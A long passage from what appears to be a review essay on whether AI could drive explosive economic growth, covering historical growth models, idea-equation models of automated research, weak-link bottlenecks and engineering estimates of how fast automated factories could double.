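The model's results also depend on the starting date. Fitted from 10,000 BC, the model makes an eventual explosion almost certain as of that date. When Roodman adds three guesses for earlier dates, going back to a million BC, it gives a 98% chance, as of a million BC, that no explosion ever happens. He suggests that language may have changed how technology develops, which is a good reason to leave the early dates out. Even so, a model whose results change this much when three uncertain figures are added is weak evidence about what human history made likely.

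### One jump or a long acceleration

In the longest reply beneath Garfinkel's essay, a commenter agrees that the figures between the year 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, but disputes the conclusion drawn from this. The commenter argues that the remaining data show growth rising over the very long run and again after 1500, where the data are better, and that a curve that accelerates throughout describes both. A series of separate exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits the period after 1500 badly, because growth rose over several centuries instead of changing at one date.

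Kremer's table supports the last point. World population grew 0.25% a year after 1500, 0.33% after 1700, 0.45% after 1750 and 0.58% after 1800. His tests for a break at 1800 are inconclusive, because he finds no break in the full series but does find one if the data stop in 1960.

But the world's growth rate can rise gradually without a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. Suppose that 1% of the world economy grows by 2% a year and the rest by 0.2%, and that these rates never change. Total growth is 0.22% at first, 0.30% after a century, 0.69% after two centuries and 1.44% after three. A statistician who saw only these totals might predict explosive growth, because the rate more than doubled in each of the last two centuries. Instead, it levels off at 2% once the fast-growing part has become nearly the whole economy. Industrialisation resembles this, since Britain changed first and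 other countries followed over the next two centuries.

A gradual rise after 1500 is therefore compatible with both views, but the levelling-off that followed fits the single jump better. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, and American output per head has shown no lasting acceleration since the nineteenth century. Anyone who accepts Roodman's curve has to treat this levelling-off as a pause. It has lasted longer than the period of earlier acceleration for which there are reliable records, except in a few well-documented countries such as England.

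Even if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, it shows that the growth rate of a whole economy can change by a large factor. AI Impacts observes that this would suggest new technologies alone can sometimes cause such a change. But the Industrial Revolution doesn't show when a second change might happen, or give any reason to expect one of the same size.

### Ten times the average, then and now

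When the argument from history doesn't use a growth curve, it usually compares growth rates before and after the Industrial Revolution. Clancy (2026) describes this argument in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* before criticising it. British output per head grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, nearly fifteen times as fast. According to this argument, people who find AI-driven growth of 20% a year incredible should remember that someone in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as incredible.

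Clancy thinks this misjudges what people in the 1700s had seen. Ten times the old average was only 0.7% a year, and single years of such growth were relatively common at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Growth at ten times today's average is much rarer. For illustration, if yearly growth averages 0.07% with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, close to the spread in British estimates for the early eighteenth century, growth exceeds 0.7% in about 43% of years. If it averages 1.7% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a year of 17% growth is more than seven standard deviations above the average and should almost never happen.

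Clancy then measures the British acceleration against the size of these yearly swings. In the illustration, growth rises from 0.07% to 1.02%, an increase of 0.95 percentage points, or 0.27 of a standard deviation. Because the modern economy has smaller swings, an increase of 0.27 standard deviations would add just over half a point today. With his own data, he finds that an acceleration like that of the Industrial Revolution would take growth in the richest economies to around 2.8% a year, which is clearly faster than today but far from explosive.

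The result depends heavily on how the British change is measured. The next table applies four measures of that change to a country whose output per head now grows by 1.7% a year.

| How to measure the British acceleration | Size | Equivalent growth today |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, 1252–1652 to 1850–1913 | 14.6 times | 25% |
| Ratio, 1707–1822 to after 1822 (Crafts and Mills) | 3.8 times | 6.5% |
| Percentage points, 1252–1652 to 1850–1913 | 0.95 points | 2.65% |
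| Clancy's scaling by yearly variation | – | about 2.8% |

The 25% comes almost entirely from the tiny medieval growth rate. If the true medieval rate was 0.03% instead of 0.07%, the same method gives 58%, and if the rate was zero, it gives infinity. A ratio whose denominator is so close to zero and so badly measured is a poor basis for any forecast. For comparison, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, which is well above Clancy's equivalent of the Industrial Revolution.

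### Is yearly variation the right yardstick?

Clancy's scaling is a good reply to the argument about incredulity, because how surprising a growth rate is depends on what people have seen before. An English farmer in 1700 had seen many years of 1% growth, but today's rich countries have almost never had a year of 20% growth.

Nobody in 1700 had seen growth of 1% a year continue for generations. One such year raises output per head by 1%, but sixty-three in a row, the length of Clancy's period from 1850 to 1913, raise it by about 90%. If each year's growth were independent and followed the illustrative medieval figures, the chance of averaging at least 1.02% over sixty-three years would be about one in sixty. The real chance must have been smaller, because the recovery from a bad harvest largely cancels out the fall. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a much bigger departure from past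 experience over a lifetime than the yearly figures suggest.

If years are independent, switching from single years to long averages doesn't change Clancy's answer, because averaging reduces the old swings and the modern ones in the same proportion. The equivalent acceleration today would be larger if good and bad years cancelled out more in the past than they do now. For example, if this cancelling halved the variation in long medieval averages but had no effect on modern ones, the equivalent acceleration in the illustration would double from 0.54 points to about 1.1, which is still far short of explosive growth.

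Errors in the old records have an effect in the same direction, because they add false swings to the medieval figures that make the acceleration look small by comparison. If half the measured variance is error, the equivalent step rises from 0.54 to about 0.77 points.

A deeper problem is that yearly swings in growth have little to do with what limits growth in the long run. Harvests, epidemics and wars caused most of the swings in medieval England, and financial crises and changes in spending cause many of those today. If central banks learned to prevent half of all recessions, growth would vary less from year to year, and the supposed equivalent of an Industrial Revolution would shrink even though machines could do the same things as before. So although Clancy's 2.8% is a good correction to the claim that history has already seen a tenfold acceleration as strange as the one some people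 now predict, it isn't an estimate of how much AI could raise growth. That depends on what AI can do and what would hold it back.

### What additive growth does to the word "exponential"

All of these comparisons use percentage rates, as if an economy grew at a constant percentage rate until something changed it. Philippon's finding that productivity grows by constant amounts makes that doubtful. In his British estimates, productivity was growing by about 0.21% a year just before the jump around 1830 and by 0.89% just after it. By 1890 the rate had fallen to 0.58%.

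An exponential curve that starts and ends at the same values as Philippon's straight line between 1830 and 1890 would grow by 0.71% a year. The two are furthest apart around 1860, when they differ by about 2%. That is well within the margin of error of the British accounts, so we can't use them to tell which is right. "Exponential" is a convenient summary of the period from 1830, but no one has established that growth was exponential then.

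This matters for a forecast because percentage growth fades after a jump to a steeper line, but not after a jump to a higher constant rate. The slope of Philippon's line rose about fourfold around 1830. If a similar jump happened in a country where productivity now grows by 1% a year, growth would rise to about 4%, then fall to 2% by the time productivity had doubled, about 25 years later. During the first decade, people could easily mistake the jump for the start of explosive growth.

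Additive growth doesn't by itself rule out a long acceleration, though. Kremer considered a case where each invention adds a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage. As long as more output leads to more people, the growth rate of the population p still rises, roughly in proportion to p^(2/3) instead of p. Growth remains hyperbolic because the number of inventors keeps increasing. Technology grows linearly only when that number stops rising.

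The American record since 1947 gives the loop less support than this suggests. The country's population more than doubled, yet in Philippon's data productivity kept rising by the same amount each year. Each person must have been adding less than before, perhaps because the easier discoveries had already been made. If that continues, adding many more researchers, human or machine, would speed up growth by less than Kremer's equation implies.

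## Economic models: when automating work and research would speed up growth

AI could increase the amount of research much faster than population growth ever has. To judge whether that would speed up growth, economists use an "idea equation", which relates progress to research effort and to how much people have already discovered.

### The idea equation

The usual form is

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

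where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they partly duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once A has doubled. This is the general version of Kremer's rule for technology, with λ in place of ψ and β in place of 1 − φ.

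For growth to stay steady, extra effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S.

With human researchers, the growth rate of technology therefore depends on how fast their number grows. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set λ at 1 and β at 3 for the whole economy, based on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At those values, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technological growth would fall to an eighth of its original rate by the time technology had doubled.

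### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their effort, S, rises in proportion to the level of technology, A. For example, an algorithm that needs half as much computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1. The table sets λ at 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes one year.

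| | λ/β = 0.8 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling takes | 1.19 years | 1 year | 0.87 years |
| Tenth doubling takes | 4.8 years | 1 year | 0.29 years |
| Ten doublings take | 25 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

In the last column, all the later doublings finish within 7.7 years of the start, however many there are. Real progress would run into some physical limit first.

The threshold separates growth that speeds up from growth that slows down, but it is a poor guide to how fast growth is. Even at a ratio of 0.8, technology improves a thousandfold in 25 years, because the loop starts fast and slows gradually. At a ratio slightly above 1, growth that starts at 1% a year could take centuries to become dramatic.

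### How strong the loop in AI research is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to measure this loop. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any further growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. **The return to research.** This is λ/β, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms improve enough each year to cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
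2. **The response of AI capability to better algorithms.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. **The response of research effort to AI capability.** There is almost no direct evidence on this number, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

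Each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. With a return to research of 1, this means that doubling an algorithm's efficiency must at least double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, which would roughly double research effort if each point raised it by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half, which is too little for the loop to sustain acceleration.

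They say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were judging their own work. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. If pay makes up a third of research costs, as in one estimate for training AI models, quadrupling researchers' productivity would raise total research effort only about 1.6 times, or 3% per point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the latest nine points, each point would have added over 16%, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

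The result depends just as much on the return to research. The next table shows what some estimates of algorithmic progress would imply if research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in their calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

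With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the same calculation implies that the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has jumped and algorithms have not improved correspondingly faster, the return to research is lower than 1. The calculation is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI companies are on, and is useful mainly for identifying what they would need to measure.

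### Why the loop could weaken

An AI system may be much better at improving some parts of an algorithm than others. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the computing power. If AI reduces the second process's computing needs to almost nothing, total efficiency nearly doubles, and then progress stops until someone improves the first. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that fade as the parts that AI has not improved limit further progress.

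Acceleration could also remain narrow. AI systems might become very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at less well-defined work. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster with little effect on the economy.

Progress in algorithms may also depend on having more computing power. The computer scientist Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recent algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, existing computers can exploit better algorithms only up to a certain level, so a sudden leap beyond that level would not help until companies had built more data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that the larger gains for large models could instead reflect what researchers chose to work on while computing power was growing quickly.

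In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the idea equation, with a constant λ, allows enough researchers to make progress arbitrarily fast. Engineers in a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many there were, because they have to build and test each change before planning the next. A million AI researchers would also need to combine what they learned and avoid repeating each other's experiments.

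Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or machines can use at once. The limit rises as tools for coordinating work improve. In the example with λ/β = 1.25, suppose doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers but raises usable effort by only 87%. Each doubling then takes 7% less time than the last, instead of 13% less. If usable effort rises by only 74%, growth doesn't accelerate. Nobody has measured this limit well. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI systems the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when adding more systems stops helping.

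### Loops through chips and the rest of the economy

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation leaves out money. If AI makes the economy richer, companies can buy more chips to run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop through output and investment together with the loops between areas of technology. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined loops outweigh diminishing returns.

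Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth on their own can do so in combination. Suppose that 10% better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 5%, and that 10% better chips raise it by another 6%. Suppose the same is true of the yearly improvement in chips. If only software improved, its growth would slow down, because making it 10% better would raise its yearly improvement by only 5%. But when both are 10% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 11%, so growth accelerates. The general test puts all these effects in a matrix and checks whether its largest eigenvalue, a measure of their combined strength, is greater than 1.

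A simple economy with one kind of technology shows what investment adds. Let s be the share of work, measured by income, that machines and AI do in both production and research. When technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1% at first. Reinvesting that gain raises output by a further s%, then s²%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − s)%. Research effort therefore rises by s/(1 − s)%, and growth is explosive if

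(λ/β) × s/(1 − s) > 1.

Capital earns about a third of income today, so s is about a third. If λ/β is 1, s has to reach a half, which means automating a quarter of the tasks that people now do. If λ/β is a third, as Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, s has to reach three-quarters, which means automating 63% of those tasks.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues find a much lower threshold, based on labour's share of income and on past returns to research in software, hardware and the wider economy. If AI automated the same proportion of tasks everywhere, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. The threshold is low mainly because returns to research have diminished much less in computer hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

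Growth would also rise before the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. As with the coal loop, the total effect is proportional to 1/(1 − r), so raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles it.

If the loops are only just strong enough to cross the threshold, output could still take many decades to take off. In their illustrative simulation, however, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

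These results rely on a strong assumption about substitution. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Under this assumption, if some tasks become free, output becomes unlimited, even if people still do everything else by hand. They say that their 13% is a statement about what is possible and that bottlenecks are likely to matter.

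### Weak links

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as another stage in a long process of automation. They found that growth could become explosive if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that tasks machines could not do might hold growth back. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, because an essential task that improves slowly limits the whole economy.

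Suppose that some tasks make up a share s of all costs, and that machines start doing them for nothing. Jones and Tonetti show that if everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the economy works like a journey with several stages. A traveller who skips stages that used to take half the time arrives twice as fast, and no improvement to those stages can save more than that. Likewise, making half of all tasks free only doubles output.

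| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (about half of all labour) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, about the average for capital and labour in a review of earlier studies. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on them.

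The formula understates the possible gain because it keeps the remaining tasks as they were. Workers whose tasks became free could move to other work. With σ at 0.5 and half of all tasks free, output could rise up to fourfold if the freed workers and machines were equally useful in the other half. That would still be a finite, one-time gain, and it would be smaller if, for example, programmers had to retrain as electricians.

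Research has weak links too. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

### Automating the remaining tasks

But the list of tasks machines can't do keeps getting shorter. Jones and Tonetti's own account of the past supports this. They estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, even though existing machines would have kept improving. Growth came mainly from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The estimate is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when. With other values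 of σ, the minimum loss ranges from 57% of productivity growth to more than all of it.

How much the remaining tasks slow growth therefore depends on how quickly machines take them over. If σ is 0.5 and people keep producing the same amount in the tasks they still do, output doubles each time AI takes over half of the remaining share. If that happens once a decade, output grows by about 7% a year. For output to grow by 30% a year, it would have to happen every two and a half years. If σ is 0.3, halving the remaining share each decade raises output by only 3% a year.

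Jones and Tonetti simulate two paths. In the first, automation continues at its historical pace across private business, and growth rises from about 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060. But that starting rate is already about twice the actual one, so this path is better read as an illustration of very fast automation than as a forecast.

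On the first path, the three possible endings look almost the same for 75 years. If AI eventually does every task, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually settles at the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. In an intermediate case, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. National growth figures for the coming decades may therefore not help much in predicting whether the last tasks can be automated.

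Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than in any scenario Jones considers. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest of those scenarios, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation of new tasks can outweigh the bottlenecks. These sources don't establish how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks. Past automation is the best evidence for that pace, but the optimists' argument rests on AI being different.

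The case for a large effect on growth would be much stronger if machines could do all the work of making goods, including making more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models of full automation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that automating production would have dramatic effects even without automated research. Human labor would no longer limit such an economy, although energy, materials and construction time still could.

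### Acemoglu's small estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the following decade. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cuts costs by 15% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.75% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

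Later that year, Aghion and the economist Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices of data and calculated a gain of about 0.7 points a year instead. The estimates can differ this much because the method multiplies several uncertain numbers. If the share of tasks and the saving are each two and a half times as high as assumed, the result is more than six times as high.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate implies that within a decade AI would add more to annual growth than steam did at its peak, when it added 0.41 percentage points. Acemoglu's estimate implies a contribution between that of steam before 1830 and that of steam from 1830 to 1850.

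Both estimates add up savings on existing tasks over ten years and leave out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, so neither is evidence against explosive growth in the long run. A similar calculation for steam in 1800 could have been accurate for the next thirty years without anticipating the railways.

### From land to labour

Land is the closest historical parallel to these models. It limited growth until production came to depend less on it. In Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred estimates, this change explains much of the acceleration in Britain's growth.

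Labour plays a similar role today. Companies can build more machines, but each extra machine adds less to output if the number of workers stays the same. If labour earns two-thirds of income and capital one-third, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%. If AI did so much of the work that labour's share of income fell to a tenth, doubling the machines would raise output by 87%, and most of the limit on growth would be gone.

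The parallel also explains why a powerful new technology might not be enough for explosive growth. Farming raised output enormously when people first adopted it, but it depended on land, so population growth absorbed most of the gains. Similarly, AI could make every worker far more productive while the economy still depended on workers. Growth would become explosive in this way only if AI replaced labour.

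### The labour share of the AI supply chain

For AI to do for labour what coal did for land, AI services would have to make up most of the economy and require very little human work to produce. That includes work throughout the supply chain, where people still design the chips, run the factories, build the data centres and generate the electricity.

One way to test this is to add up the wages behind each dollar spent on AI. Suppose customers pay an AI company $100. The company pays $25 to its own staff and $60 to a data centre, and keeps $15 as profit. The data centre pays $6 in wages and $40 for chips, buildings and power. Its suppliers, and their own suppliers, pay a total of $14 in wages. The AI company's own labour share is 25%, but the labour share of the whole chain is 25 + 6 + 14, or 45%.

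An economist could estimate this share from present-day data, without predicting what AI will be able to do. Researchers could each study a different industry and combine their results. If the share fell steadily as the AI industry grew, that would suggest AI was becoming less dependent on people. Economists don't seem to have made a thorough estimate yet, so nobody knows how large the share is or whether it is falling.

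However, a low labour share could be misleading. If chips are scarce and their makers double the price, wages become a smaller part of the total even though each chip takes just as much work to make. An input can also be essential even when it is a small share of costs, as with coal. If only a few engineers can keep a chip factory running, their pay may be 2% of costs today, but the factory can't expand tenfold without more of them. As the industry grows, their wages would rise and so would labour's share. It is therefore more informative to track how the share changes as the industry expands, along with how much human work each chip or data centre requires.

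### Where the parallel fails

Land's share of British income fell by about half between 1770 and 1860. Labour's share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s, but it may be too early to see a similar decline because AI is still a small part of the economy.

Labour also has a much wider range of uses than farmland. Coal could replace the fuel that land produced without replacing the food, and Britain imported cotton and later much of its grain. The world can't import labour, so AI and robots would have to do the work, from nursing to rewiring old houses.

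People don't eat ten times as much when they become ten times as rich, so food took a smaller share of spending as incomes grew, which helped the economy move away from land. As people get richer still, they may well spend a larger share of their income on health care, teaching and other services that now depend heavily on people. Unless machines can provide those services and customers accept them, labour could remain important even if AI made most other things very cheap.

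In one respect, though, replacing labour could have a much larger effect than replacing land did. As Britain came to depend less on land, it still depended on workers, and England's population grew by only about 10% a decade. An economy that depended less on workers would rely mainly on machines, which do not take twenty years to raise as workers do. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That pace could continue without people only if machines could also build the chip factories and power stations.

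## Engineering estimates: how fast robots and factories could build more of themselves

The growth rate of an economy without workers would depend on how quickly its factories, power stations and robots could produce more of themselves. This part of the case for AI-driven growth has the closest parallel in the use of steam and coal. A coal mine burned some of its coal to raise more, and an automated factory would use some of its output to build the next factory.

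### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note that they describe as rough, expect this loop to develop in three stages.

Before robots are good enough, AI would direct human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-off gain of about tenfold in physical output. They multiply a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

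The true gain is probably less than a tripling. Top firms do well partly because they have better workers, so the gains from better workers and better firms overlap. Twice as many workers using the same machines would also produce less than twice as much. A tripling looks especially high compared with the estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, one of four technical posts from 2026 by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. He reports that a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and that AI could plausibly close about a third of such gaps. That would be a gain of about 17%.

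The feedback loop proper starts when robots can do all physical work. No single robot would copy itself. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the robots that run them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that this network could double in about a year, using today's physical technology:

- **Factories.** American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, capital could reproduce its own value in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster.
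- **Robots.** A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, could earn $240,000. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, which raises the estimate to one to two years, but cheap AI labour in robot production brings it back to about one.

The appendix ends with a more cautious estimate, a doubling time "on the order of a few years". The factory estimate includes all manufacturers, even makers of food and medicines, whose plants can't build machines. The robot estimate assumes that the price of the work stays the same, but it would fall once millions of robots competed to do it.

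Robots should also become cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on costs in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles every three doublings, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take less than five years in total, so growth would be hyperbolic until it hit a physical limit.

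The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines would build larger structures. Smaller things can reproduce faster, so Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate a limit on how fast these machines could multiply. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests doubling times of days or weeks. The animals are evidence that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that machines copying themselves at that speed could also build large structures such as power stations.

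### Why the software loop would come first

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate research before physical work. Companies have many documents and recordings that show how people do office tasks, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Software also doesn't have to deal with the complications of handling physical objects.

They also expect physical growth to be slower at first. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles in a year or less. They estimate that the number of robots would double in one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but would need years to make millions of robots.

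Better control software could still improve robots quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but notes that surgical robots can be more precise than human hands when a person controls them. Binder (2026) makes a similar point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. In his view, the remote manipulators used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s lacked a competent controller that cost less than a person.

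### What input-output tables imply

Binder's estimate is more detailed. The American government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Steelmakers buy ore and electricity, machine builders buy steel, and mines and power companies buy machines. Binder combined the 2017 tables with data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. He then assumed that robots and computers replaced workers, and calculated the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together.

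*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year without any new technology beyond what automation requires. The doubling time would be nine months if every plant ran around the clock, or 1.2 years at a less extreme pace. Allowing for some consumption raises these figures to 1.2 and 2.2 years. Part 3 estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if producers also changed their methods to suit cheap robot labour.

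Today's economy grows far more slowly with the same equipment because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. More factories would also add little without workers to run them.

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models how the present American economy could become one. In the model, machinery output doubles within months, but energy supply takes roughly four to five years to double under realistic conditions. The second doubling takes about two more years.

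Binder's results broadly agree with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two studies aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit him as one of the people who suggested their factory method.

### Physical expansion and measured GDP

These doubling times refer to physical output, not GDP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same distinction, because industries that become much more productive often shrink as a share of GDP. American farms, for example, produce far more than they did in 1900 but now account for less than 1% of GDP. New kinds of products also make GDP hard to compare over time.

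Suppose factories double their output every year, while services that depend on people don't grow. To calculate GDP growth, statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. If factory goods make up half of spending, GDP grows by about 41% a year. If falling prices reduce their share to a tenth, GDP grows by only about 7%. An economy could therefore double its stock of machines every year without reaching the 30% growth that economists usually call explosive.

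### How a small amount of human work comes to set the pace

Suppose a stock of machines worth 100 makes new machines worth 50 each year, so that it reproduces its own value in two years. Another 10% of the stock wears out each year. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of industry in space, uses this rule for such a stock:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of stock − share that wears out

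If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 50% − 10%, or 40% a year, and doubles in about two years. If they reinvest half, it grows by 15% and takes five years to double.

Now suppose a tenth of the supply chain's work still needs people, and their number is fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between human and machine work, yearly output is 50 × K/(0.9 + 0.1K), where K is the stock relative to its starting size. The table assumes the owners reinvest everything.

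| Year | Stock if machines do everything | Stock if a tenth of the work needs people | Growth in the next year if a tenth needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 27% |
| 10 | 29 | 12 | 14% |
| 20 | 837 | 26 | 4% |

At first, the tenth of the work that people do hardly matters. By year 20, the machines could do their own part much faster, but people can't do theirs fast enough to match. The stock of machines stops growing at 41 times its starting size, when all new machines go to replace worn-out ones.

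Binder replies that workers who lose other jobs could do the remaining tasks. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. In the example, having ten times as many people to do the tenth of the work that still requires them would delay the slowdown by between six and seven years. But this works only if those people can learn the jobs, and a former warehouse worker can't quickly take over from a specialist who adjusts chip-making machines.

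A scarce component can have the same effect as scarce labour. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* points out that extra steel can't make up for missing electronics or actuators, the devices that move a robot's joints.

### Electricity, chips and construction today

American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to *Scientific American*, which cites projections of 325 to 580 TWh by 2028. At the projected growth rates, consumption would double every 2.4 to 4.8 years. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, says data centres and new factories have already ended two decades of flat electricity demand.

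The industrial loop would need a much larger expansion of electricity supply. The United States generates roughly 4,300 TWh a year. Doubling that in four years would mean adding 11 to 30 times the projected increase in data-centre use between 2024 and 2028. Binder assumes that robots would do the building, so today's pace doesn't refute his estimate, but the power industry would have to expand much faster than it does now.

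New power stations and data centres also need permits and a connection to the grid. Part 3 assumes no regulatory delays. It also leaves out the waiting lists for turbines and transformers, some several years long, because they reflect a backlog of orders rather than the time needed to build the equipment. Leaving out these waits makes sense once suppliers have expanded, but it is too optimistic for the first few years, when a builder would have to join the queue.

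Energy could remain a limit even without these delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates that solar installations built with current technology take about 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build them, so an economy that ran on them could not double every few months. Binder thinks thin, short-lived panels could eventually reduce the doubling time to weeks, but some of the technology isn't yet in large-scale production.

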